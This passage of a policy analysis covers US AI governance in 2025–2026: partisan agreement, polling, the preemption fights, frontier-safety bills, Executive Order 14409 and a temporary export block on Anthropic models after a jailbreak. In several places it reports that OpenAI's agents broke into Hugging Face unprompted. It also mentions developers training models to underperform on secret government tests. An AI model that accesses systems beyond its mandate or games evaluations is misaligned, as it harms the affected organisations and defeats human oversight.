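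In an essay that month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that many safety advocates, including his company, had concentrated on transparency laws, chip controls and data about AI's effects on jobs because these "felt like all that was possible". The earlier agreement therefore rested partly on safety advocates asking for little. Amodei thought the evidence of AI's power and risks had since become undeniable. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* now calls for legal requirements on frontier developers and opposes preemption unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes.

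The third reason is the drafters' competence. Mowshowitz thought they knew what they were doing, and Ball's own account supports this. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball describes choosing specific actions that agencies could take with their existing powers and budgets. He also advises policy writers to look for unusual coalitions that an idea can bring together. He told The Cognitive Revolution that part of the aim was to find reasonable steps that people did not have to fight over.

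Ball also limited who could object. Most agencies saw only the parts that concerned them until the last minute, and he had already used AI models to simulate their complaints. He believed a public draft could have caused political scandals and alarmed companies. He may have been right, but because the draft was kept secret, no one can know what the plan would have looked like after a public debate.

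Good drafting is hard to test as an explanation for cross-party acceptance, because people tend to find a plan competent when they agree with it. Gladstone's proposals were detailed and still got nowhere. Ball designed the Action Plan to avoid fights, but he expected critics to attack it from every direction because it came from Trump. He was surprised at how few fights it caused, so the design probably doesn't fully explain its acceptance.

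### Goals nobody opposes

In *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), the political scientist Donald Stokes distinguished position issues from valence issues. Parties take different sides on a position issue, such as tax rates. On a valence issue, nearly all voters want the same thing, such as prosperity or honest government, and each party tries to persuade them that it is the one to deliver it.

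Most goals in national AI strategies are valence issues, since hardly anyone opposes new jobs, better hospitals or national security. Stokes's idea implies that an opposition party will accept the goal without endorsing the government's plan, and will attack the government's ability to reach it. Lantsman did this in Canada, as did Mak in Britain.

The idea explains less about the American dispute, where the Democrats took different positions on state power and political neutrality. Lewis's call to regulate AI before expanding its use also differed from the Liberals' approach.

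A goal that everyone shares also doesn't guarantee support for the means, because people can still disagree about what to give up for it or whether the danger is real. Preventing human extinction is probably about as pure a valence issue as there is, yet Gladstone's proposals for it failed.

### The same measure for different reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorized agreement" in the 1990s for cases where people agree on a decision without agreeing on why it is right. For example, two people may support the same law to protect an endangered species, one because they believe animals have rights and the other because the species could yield a medicine.

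Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied this idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They hoped that people concerned about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people concerned about more advanced AI could work for the same policies while still disagreeing about which problem mattered more.

Interpretability research in the Action Plan is a good example of such an agreement, because one research programme could help groups with different concerns. The White House wants it because soldiers need predictable systems. Anthropic wants it because the company expects very powerful AI. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution about a third group, conservatives who distrust technology companies and want to know whether a model has hidden political leanings. They soon ask how anyone can tell what a model will do, which safety researchers have been asking for years.

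The explanation fits single measures well but whole plans badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which defends civil liberties online, supported the plan's work on testing and the security of AI systems, but called the plan a missed opportunity because it would also weaken the federal risk guide and discourage state laws. So the two groups that Stix and Maas had hoped to bring together mostly ended up on opposite sides. Safety advocates gained some of what they wanted, while civil rights groups stood to lose existing protections.

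Such agreements also tend to end when a decision depends on why each side supported them. For example, a general and a safety researcher can both support testing AI models for deception. If a model fails, the general may still want to use it under supervision, while the researcher may want the developer to stop training it.

### Rivalry with China

The need to beat China is a popular explanation for agreement in Washington, and it is partly right. Meta and the trade association TechNet both stressed that need in their praise. Mowshowitz observed that nearly everyone involved, including people who worry about human extinction, wanted to strengthen America's position against China.

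But the shared rivalry with China did not win over the Democrats, and the administration's critics used it to argue against chip sales. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said that selling H20 chips to China threatened American dominance in AI. Anthropic argued against the sales by quoting the plan on denying computing power to adversaries. The Center for AI Safety disputed the idea of a race that one country must win.

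Canada's case is roughly similar, but the concern is dependence on American companies rather than competition from China. Carney promised "sovereign" AI, and Mozilla praised him for not renting it from a few foreign providers. Lewis also distrusted those providers, whom he called "MAGA-aligned billionaires", but he thought the government should regulate them and attacked the strategy for not doing so.

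### Vague wording

There is only weak evidence that vague plans please more people by letting readers fill in their own hopes. The Action Plan was praised partly for being specific. In *The Week in AI Governance*, Mowshowitz contrasts its many actionable proposals with China's plan of the same week, which he describes as mostly general gestures and a statement of goals. In Canada, vagueness became the main complaint.

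Vagueness did help with chip exports. The White House did not say which chips China could buy, so supporters and opponents of the H20 sales could both endorse the chapter. But it hurt on state laws, where Consumer Reports complained that nobody could tell which laws the administration would call "burdensome" or which funds were at risk. How generously people read a vague promise tends to depend on how much they trust the government making it, which may be why vague wording does so little to reduce opposition between parties.

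### Who has to pay

The explanation that fits the most cases is that people accept measures that place little burden on them. It also helps to separate the effect of naming an extreme risk from the effect of acting on it.

| | Measures that cost little | Measures that cost someone a good deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Names extreme AI risk** | Senate roadmap: both parties signed | Gladstone report: the government did not adopt its main proposals |
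| **Does not name it** | Action Plan's research and testing: both camps approved | Action Plan's funding condition and neutrality rule: strong opposition |

The senators kept the support of their Republican colleagues while mentioning the dangers of AGI. The White House did not mention those dangers, yet it provoked strong opposition. In these cases, costs seem to matter more to acceptance than whether the document names the risk. Four entries are too few to prove this, especially as the documents differ in authors, timing and much else.

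The screening rule in the Action Plan is one exception. Laboratories and DNA suppliers would have to pay for it, yet it was among the most praised measures in the plan. The cost was probably small, and it fell on groups with little reason to fight over a plan about AI. Canada's strategy is another exception. It mostly gave money away and required little of companies, but both opposition parties attacked it. Low costs can make agreement possible between people who disagree about AI, but opposition parties still have other reasons to oppose a plan.

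Costs also help explain what the American parties still disagree about. Republicans and Democrats both accept that the government should be able to test frontier models. In June 2026, Trump asked companies to voluntarily give the government early access. Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, agreed in *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump's Latest AI Executive Order* that the risks were real, but objected that companies could still release powerful models without any meaningful evaluation.

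## Polls, votes and bills: where agreement between parties ends

Most American voters in both parties want mandatory safety rules for advanced AI, and members of both parties have sponsored bills to create them. Congress has passed none of those bills. The longest dispute has been over whether federal law should override, or preempt, state AI laws. It has divided Republicans from one another as well as from Democrats.

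### Safety rules, testing and speed

In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that favours regulation, asked 1,228 Americans to choose between approaches to AI. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% chose to require companies to take safety measures and get a government board's approval before deploying an advanced model, while 7% preferred to leave developers unregulated. Support for these requirements was 74% among both Democrats and Republicans.

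The exact tie was partly luck. If each party made up about a third of the sample, each figure had a margin of error of at least four points, so the poll could easily have missed a real five-point gap.

Most later polls did find a gap between the parties. The table includes a second AIPI poll, reported in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, and a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) gives that survey's figures by party. The question on speed is from an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The question on deepfakes is from a survey published by CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre.

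| Question | Pollster | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should the law require labels on publicly shared deepfakes? | University of Maryland | 81% yes | 83% yes |
| Should a government board approve advanced models before deployment? | AIPI, January 2025 | 74% yes | 74% yes |
| Should the government formally review the most advanced models before wide release? | AIPI, 2026 | 76% yes | 64% yes |
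| Should Congress give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law? | AIPI, January 2025 | 63% yes | 48% yes |
| Has the government done too little to regulate AI? | Annenberg, 2026 | 77% yes | 53% yes |
| Is AI developing too fast? | AP-NORC, October 2026 | about three-quarters yes | about half yes |

The parties differ most on the two general judgements, whether the government has done too little and whether AI is developing too fast. Some Republicans may have been reluctant to tell Annenberg that a Republican administration had done too little, but a majority of Republicans still said so.

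In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults, including most people in each party, also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Loss of human control is the risk that national plans most often leave out. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents could call everything important, and most also gave high ratings to protecting workers, the environment and economic growth. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to growth and to competition with China.

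A question that forces a choice is more informative. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll that asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose rapid development, but most Republicans also chose careful development.

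These answers are awkward for the White House, which built its Action Plan around an AI race. Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, told Politico's *Poll* (2026) that Republican voters generally do not believe having no regulation is the best outcome.

### Adding a party's name

Most of these questions described a policy without saying which party had proposed it. Naming politicians may widen the gap between parties. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump. That is a gap of 65 points, compared with 24 points on whether the government has done too little.

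The 65-point gap was still the smallest of any issue in the survey, and the gaps on immigration and the economy were 75 points or more. But ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* greatly exaggerates when it reports that the partisan gap on AI regulation shrinks to almost nothing.

The two Annenberg questions differ in more than the names, so they do not isolate the effect of party, as an experiment can. In two experiments, Ma and Miles (2025) described a hypothetical free trade agreement to Americans and randomly varied which parties supported it. In both, people were significantly less favourable to the agreement if their own party opposed it or the rival party supported it.

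Voters might respond to their party differently on AI than on trade. Many people know little about AI policy, which could make them rely more on their party, but the parties have sent mixed signals about AI, so voters may not know their party's position. The trade result is still a good reason to expect that the 74% support among Republicans for a government approval board would fall if a Democratic president proposed one.

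Arguments can also change poll answers without mentioning a party. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidising the use of AI. The experiment did not cover catastrophic risk, but it suggests that some of the support for AI rules is easily changed.

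Supporters of the German Greens, like American Democrats, were more likely than supporters of other parties to want companies to moderate what AI systems produce, for purposes such as safety and reducing bias. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) attributes this partly to signals from party leaders. That is plausible, but the survey compared people who had already chosen a party, and some may have chosen the Greens because they like regulation.

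American opinion has also become more partisan on some points. According to The Washington Times (2026), Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans viewed them more favourably and Democrats hardly favourably at all. In late 2025 Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that the parties were equally worried about AI but divided on regulation. The parties seem to be diverging more over whom to trust with AI than over whether it is dangerous.

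### Polls on state laws

Pollsters can get almost opposite answers about preemption by changing the question. A December 2025 survey of 1,000 registered voters, commissioned by the advocacy group Building America's Future, asked whether it was better to have one national standard set by the federal government or to let each state set its own. Respondents preferred one national standard by 53% to 33%, and it led among both Trump and Harris voters (Reyner, 2025, *Fabrizio Poll*).

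The Fox News poll ended the day this one began. Fox News asked who should regulate AI, and only 24% of respondents chose Congress, while 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 11% the president.

Earlier in 2025, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 59% of voters opposed a ten-year ban on state regulation. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, also included an argument in one question, that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", so it is unsurprising that 81% agreed.

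These results are less contradictory than they seem, because a national standard would replace state rules with a federal one and a bare ban would not. In the Common Sense Media poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, an option the December survey did not offer.

Demand Progress (2025) named the parties in its questions, asking whether Democratic leaders should "work hard to block Republicans' policy" or seek a compromise with the Trump administration. Of the Democrats in the sample of 2,257 likely voters, 56% wanted their leaders to block the policy, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. That is a modest majority, given that the question offered fighting the other party as an option.

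### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote, with only Republican support. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Senate Republicans changed the moratorium into a funding condition, under which states that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

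Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues note in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that seventeen Republican governors had publicly opposed the moratorium. But the vote makes the Senate look more united against it than it was. Ted Cruz, the Republican who had led the campaign for the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with a colleague failed. Senators who wanted a shorter ban, or a ban paired with federal safety rules, could vote the same way as senators who wanted no ban at all.

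The White House revived the idea three weeks later through the Action Plan's condition on AI-related funding. That autumn Republicans tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed the bill without it.

Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Democrats, some of Trump's supporters, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the order. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also opposed preemption and had tried to pass his own AI bill.

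In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to override state laws. A week later six senators introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to stop the December order from taking effect, and five House members introduced a companion bill. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026) names only Democrats as sponsors. Many Republicans disliked preemption, but none sponsored this attempt to overturn an order signed by Trump. This is about what the trade experiments would predict, although the Democrats may not have tried hard to recruit Republican sponsors.

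### A trade of safety rules for state laws

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had co-chaired the House task force on AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years in exchange for federal safety rules. OpenAI had suggested a similar trade in its comments on the Action Plan, but its version relied on voluntary testing.

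The draft answers all six of the questions used earlier to judge national plans:

| Question | Answer in the June 2026 draft |
| --- | --- |
| Risk named? | Yes: AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out cyberattacks or acts harmfully without meaningful human oversight |
| Action? | Published safety plans and independent audits |
| Agency? | CAISI |
| Deadline? | An audit every six months |
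| Money? | $300 million for CAISI over three years |
| Consequence? | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |

It also sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. An event would count if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or destroyed more than $1 billion of property, which is a far lower bar than the term usually implies. The duties would apply only to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

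Two more Democrats and two more Republicans backed the draft, but the opposition also crossed party lines. Ted Lieu, Obernolte's former Democratic co-chair on the task force, joined a statement that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The consumer group Public Citizen and the union federation AFL-CIO attacked the preemption. According to Hendrix, two technology trade associations supported the draft, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that other industry groups objected to the audits.

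Safety advocates liked the draft's rules but objected to the preemption of state laws that came with them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control. He also said that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection, ArcaMax reports.

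Steinhauser's objection is partly wrong, because the draft would still let states regulate how people use AI and enforce their general consumer protection laws. The objection is stronger for laws on how companies build models, because the draft would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The federal rule on audits would be stricter than the Illinois law, which requires an independent audit once a year. But the federal rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

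By August the draft had stalled because of the opposition to preemption, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

### Ten bills that offended nobody

Congress made faster progress on AI bills that did not regulate developers. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved ten of them, most unanimously. Mondaq lists three that passed 29–0:

- The CREATE AI Act would give researchers more access to computing power and data through a national research resource.
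- The AI Security and Innovation Act would improve how government and industry coordinate on securing AI systems.
- The AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act would have NIST write voluntary guidelines.

Like the Action Plan's research and testing measures, all three would spend public money or offer advice without requiring any company to change what it does.

Even unanimous support in committee did not get the bills a vote in the full House. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none had reached the floor. He counts eleven bills and gives the month as July. The discrepancy may have arisen because Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills, which went to several committees.

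### Tougher bills after the Hugging Face break-in

News that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face prompted bills that would constrain developers much more. Several had sponsors from both parties.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of their draft on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, with the same four colleagues. Whitford (2026) reports in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* that they narrowed the preemption in response to criticism, and that the bill would let the Commerce Department suspend a model's deployment in an emergency. On the same day, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut them down.

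In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require government testing of AI systems before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the tests would be run from the Energy Department and apply to any developer using more than a set amount of computing power. In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender's (2026) *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

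Shared sponsorship is weak evidence of agreement between the parties, since it takes only one willing member from each. A better test is whether party leaders will schedule a vote, and the Republican leaders were in no hurry. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development that month, Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

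### Three proposals after the midterms

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026, beginning in January. Trahan was already reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. She also added audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

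This suggests preemption was part of what Obernolte wanted in return for federal safety rules. It isn't proof, because Trahan changed several things at once and was still talking to him in December.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her revised bill with two others. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in force.

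| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Audits and disclosure, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |
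| Status in early December 2026 | July version in committee; revision has no Republican co-lead | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in addressing the risks that national plans leave out. It would let CAISI require a developer to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable if their models unintentionally harmed third parties, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

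Most of these measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, although the commerce secretary could halt a model in an emergency almost immediately. If AI capabilities keep growing at their recent pace, the standards would first apply to models far more capable than those Congress had in mind.

Maloy, the only Republican behind the strongest of the three bills, gave reasons that a conservative could easily accept. She said that companies should show they have done their homework, and that the bill leaves room for her state, Utah, to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The states' rights argument, which had helped to defeat preemption a year earlier, here helped to win a Republican's support for federal regulation.

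### Party, level of government or cost

State politics is an earlier example of agreement on AI weakening. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four debates over AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois had passed since 2019. They found broad support in both parties, even for regulation. Neither party yet owned the issue, and legislators deferred to academics whom both sides trusted.

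Sponsors could also choose which existing policy area to attach AI to, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". For example, a sponsor who wants to limit an algorithm that sets insurance prices could present the bill as routine insurance regulation, which few people fight about, or as a measure against racial discrimination, on which the parties already have fixed positions. Presenting it as insurance regulation is more likely to win votes from both parties.

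Jacobson and colleagues conclude that these openings narrowed as AI became tied to issues associated with one party, lobbying became better organised, and debate moved from mild measures to stronger ones. The study probably overstates the early agreement between parties, because it examined only bills that passed and only 129 of the 7,355 legislators the researchers emailed took part. Its account of why agreement declined still fits Congress well, where research bills passed 29–0 while bills with binding powers remained pending.

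Party membership alone doesn't reliably predict who supports preemption. Republican governors opposed the moratorium, and three House Democrats supported a draft with three years of preemption. The list of sponsors for the GUARDRAILS Act suggests that party loyalty shows more clearly when a measure is associated with the president.

The level of government matters, but few of the people involved have a fixed view on which level should regulate AI. Most Democrats who defended state laws also wanted a federal law. They objected to losing state protections without a federal replacement, or with one they considered too weak or too temporary. That objection disappeared once the federal rules became a minimum that states could exceed. But some Republicans and companies then lost their main reason to support a federal law, because they had wanted one set of rules for the whole country.

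Cost to industry explains why the mildest bills moved first, but it doesn't explain the parties' positions on chip exports. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026, after allegations that a customer of Nvidia had helped restricted chips to reach China, Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding export restrictions to the annual defence bill. One version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would cost Nvidia a great deal and reverse the Trump administration's decision to approve some sales. Both parties will evidently impose large costs on a technology company when the stated purpose is to keep something from China.

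The parties disagree most clearly over whether the government should be able to overrule a developer about its own model. Leading Democrats mostly say it should. Republicans are split. Hawley, Moran and Maloy have sponsored bills that would grant such powers, while Trump has preferred voluntary commitments. In the polls, most Republican voters are closer to the sponsors than to Trump, at least when the question does not mention him.

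That split will decide what the new Congress can pass. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and ending debate there usually takes 60 votes, so they will need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat votes yes. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members, while the SAFE AI Act has the support of one Republican.

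## What governments carried out and what they added later

While bills on frontier models waited in Congress, the Trump administration dealt with them by executive order, emergency restriction and voluntary agreement. Most of these actions concerned AI-enabled cyberattacks, a danger that America's AI Action Plan had already named. On loss of control, which the plan had left out, the administration obtained only a voluntary promise from six companies. Britain and the EU also added measures in 2026, and in October the British government began planning for AI agents that cause serious harm.

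### What followed from the plan's safety provisions

The best-documented early follow-up had little to do with catastrophic risk. Edwards (2026), in *White House AI Action Plan*, lists the main steps of the first five months. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies which terms on political neutrality to put in contracts for large language models, and gave them until 11 March 2026 to change their procedures. An executive order that December created a task force to challenge some state AI laws. The Departments of Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs and State published their own AI strategies. Edwards writes for a news site aimed at government contractors, which may explain the attention to purchasing.

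The White House's list of AI orders, on the web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, shows a similar pattern. Trump signed three orders with the plan, followed by one on childhood cancer, one on AI in scientific research and the one on state laws. The next order came on 2 June 2026, more than ten months after the plan, and was the first with "security" in its title.

The list shows where the president used his own authority, but agencies can act without an order. Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, chose many of its actions because agencies could take them without one. DARPA, for example, could fund interpretability research from its regular budget, and evidence of that would appear in its grants and contracts.

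CAISI appears to have examined one of Anthropic's models in June 2026. But the June order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are powerful enough for government review. The agencies that design the review must consult NIST, which houses CAISI, but the order never mentions CAISI. The centre may still do much of the technical work, but the order does not guarantee it a role and provides no new money.

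The June order partly followed up on the plan's proposals on incident response. It required the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to issue directives within 30 days on defending civilian government systems, and it created a clearinghouse for software flaws. These measures help keep attackers out, but they would be of little use to a hospital whose own AI agent had started deleting patient records, which is closer to what the plan's revised playbooks were supposed to cover.

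The June order does not cover interpretability research, the screening of DNA orders or location checks on chips. A general lack of money for AI does not explain these omissions well, because in July the administration committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, its programme for AI in science. Mondaq reports that part of this money will fund the use of AI to detect biological threats and trace their source. Detection could help once a pathogen is spreading, but screening could stop someone from getting the DNA to make it.

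### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. No American law or plan had required Anthropic to withhold the model.

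Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Mythos prompted the June order. Trump was due to sign a version in May but called it off. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the access requested from developers before release fell from 90 days in earlier drafts to up to 30 in the final text.

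Executive Order 14409 sets out a review in four steps:

1. Security agencies develop a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models.
2. The NSA director sets the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, for example operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses.

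The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, who get the model before the public does. Press reports often describe them as the time before public release, so the government may see a model earlier than those reports suggest. But 30 days is a maximum, and because the arrangement is voluntary, a developer could offer two days or none.

The review also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order does not call for tests of whether a model evades control. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This measure addresses misuse, because the crimes the order cites generally require a person to have intended them. It would have done little about the OpenAI agents that broke into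 Hugging Face, because nobody had told them to.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order, and a memorandum on military and intelligence AI that followed within days, as a turn towards caution after a period when companies faced relatively few restrictions. This reading fits the order better than the memorandum, which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools.

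### Eighteen days without a rulebook

About two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak (a way to get around safeguards) in Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify removing a product from everyone.

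Export controls restrict access by foreign nationals, including those who work in the United States. Anthropic had no way to identify such users in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone, including U.S. citizens. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the government, and four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis.

White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, along with federal agencies and national laboratories, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had blocked the particular jailbreak and had begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google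 on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments.

The government had thus replaced a demand that no developer could meet with one that Anthropic could meet within weeks. The result was probably sensible, but neither the company nor its customers could have predicted it from a published rule. Ball said that the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". He was about to join OpenAI, so he had an interest, but he was also criticising an administration he had worked for.

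OpenAI had a similar experience at the end of the month, when it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of American organisations that the White House had vetted. It had not planned to restrict the models but did so at the White House's request. Order 14409 created no licensing requirement, but within four weeks of its signing two leading developers had in practice needed the government's consent for a release.

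### A clearinghouse and an unpublished framework

Using AI to find security flaws helps defenders only if someone fixes the flaws before attackers find them. The June order therefore required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse with industry within 30 days. The administration announced it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes it as already operating when it was announced, so the agencies may have formed it on time.

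The clearinghouse uses frontier models to analyse reports of software flaws, ranks the flaws by urgency and passes warnings and fixes to government and private defenders. Coordination could prevent much duplicated work, such as ten companies each scanning the same open-source software. The clearinghouse could also create a new danger, because a central store of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for attackers. The White House (2026) cites "existing authorities and resources", which suggests that federal agencies are running the clearinghouse on their current budgets.

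The framework for reviewing models was due 60 days after the order, on 1 August. Two days later, an official said it had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August and that those present agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish it, so the public cannot see which models it covers, where the thresholds are or which partners get early access.

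American officials have a good case for keeping the exact tests secret. A hostile government that knew them could learn which abilities those officials fear most, and a developer could train a model to do badly on them. The case is weaker for not telling the public how many days of access companies have agreed to give, or what officials will do if a model scores above the threshold. Hospitals and banks that are not trusted partners also have a practical reason to want to know who the partners are.

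### A new name and a joint promise

In late September the White House produced two documents with "super intelligence" in the title, only one of which relates to safety.

The executive order of 29 September requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Its full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not mention loss of control, risk or safety. The new term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law, so it covers even simple systems such as a tax office's chatbot. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress that better reflects what the technology can do.

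The order probably explains why CAISI has "Super Intelligence" in its new name. It also makes the term less useful for coding American government documents. Searching for "superintelligence" used to be a fair way to find passages about AI far more capable than people. In documents written after September 2026, the same search will find almost every passage about AI if it also matches the two-word spelling.

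The other document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a one-page agreement that the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with Trump the same day. They met amid concern over AI agents that had got into other organisations' systems, which OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers:

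- The company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from hacking or gaining access to systems unintentionally.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the rest.

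The accord comes closer to addressing loss of control than the Action Plan or the June order. It commits companies to monitor the "alignment" of their models, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend, and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). OpenAI's agents had already done this. The accord also covers training, where the government's review of finished models would come too late to catch problems as they arise.

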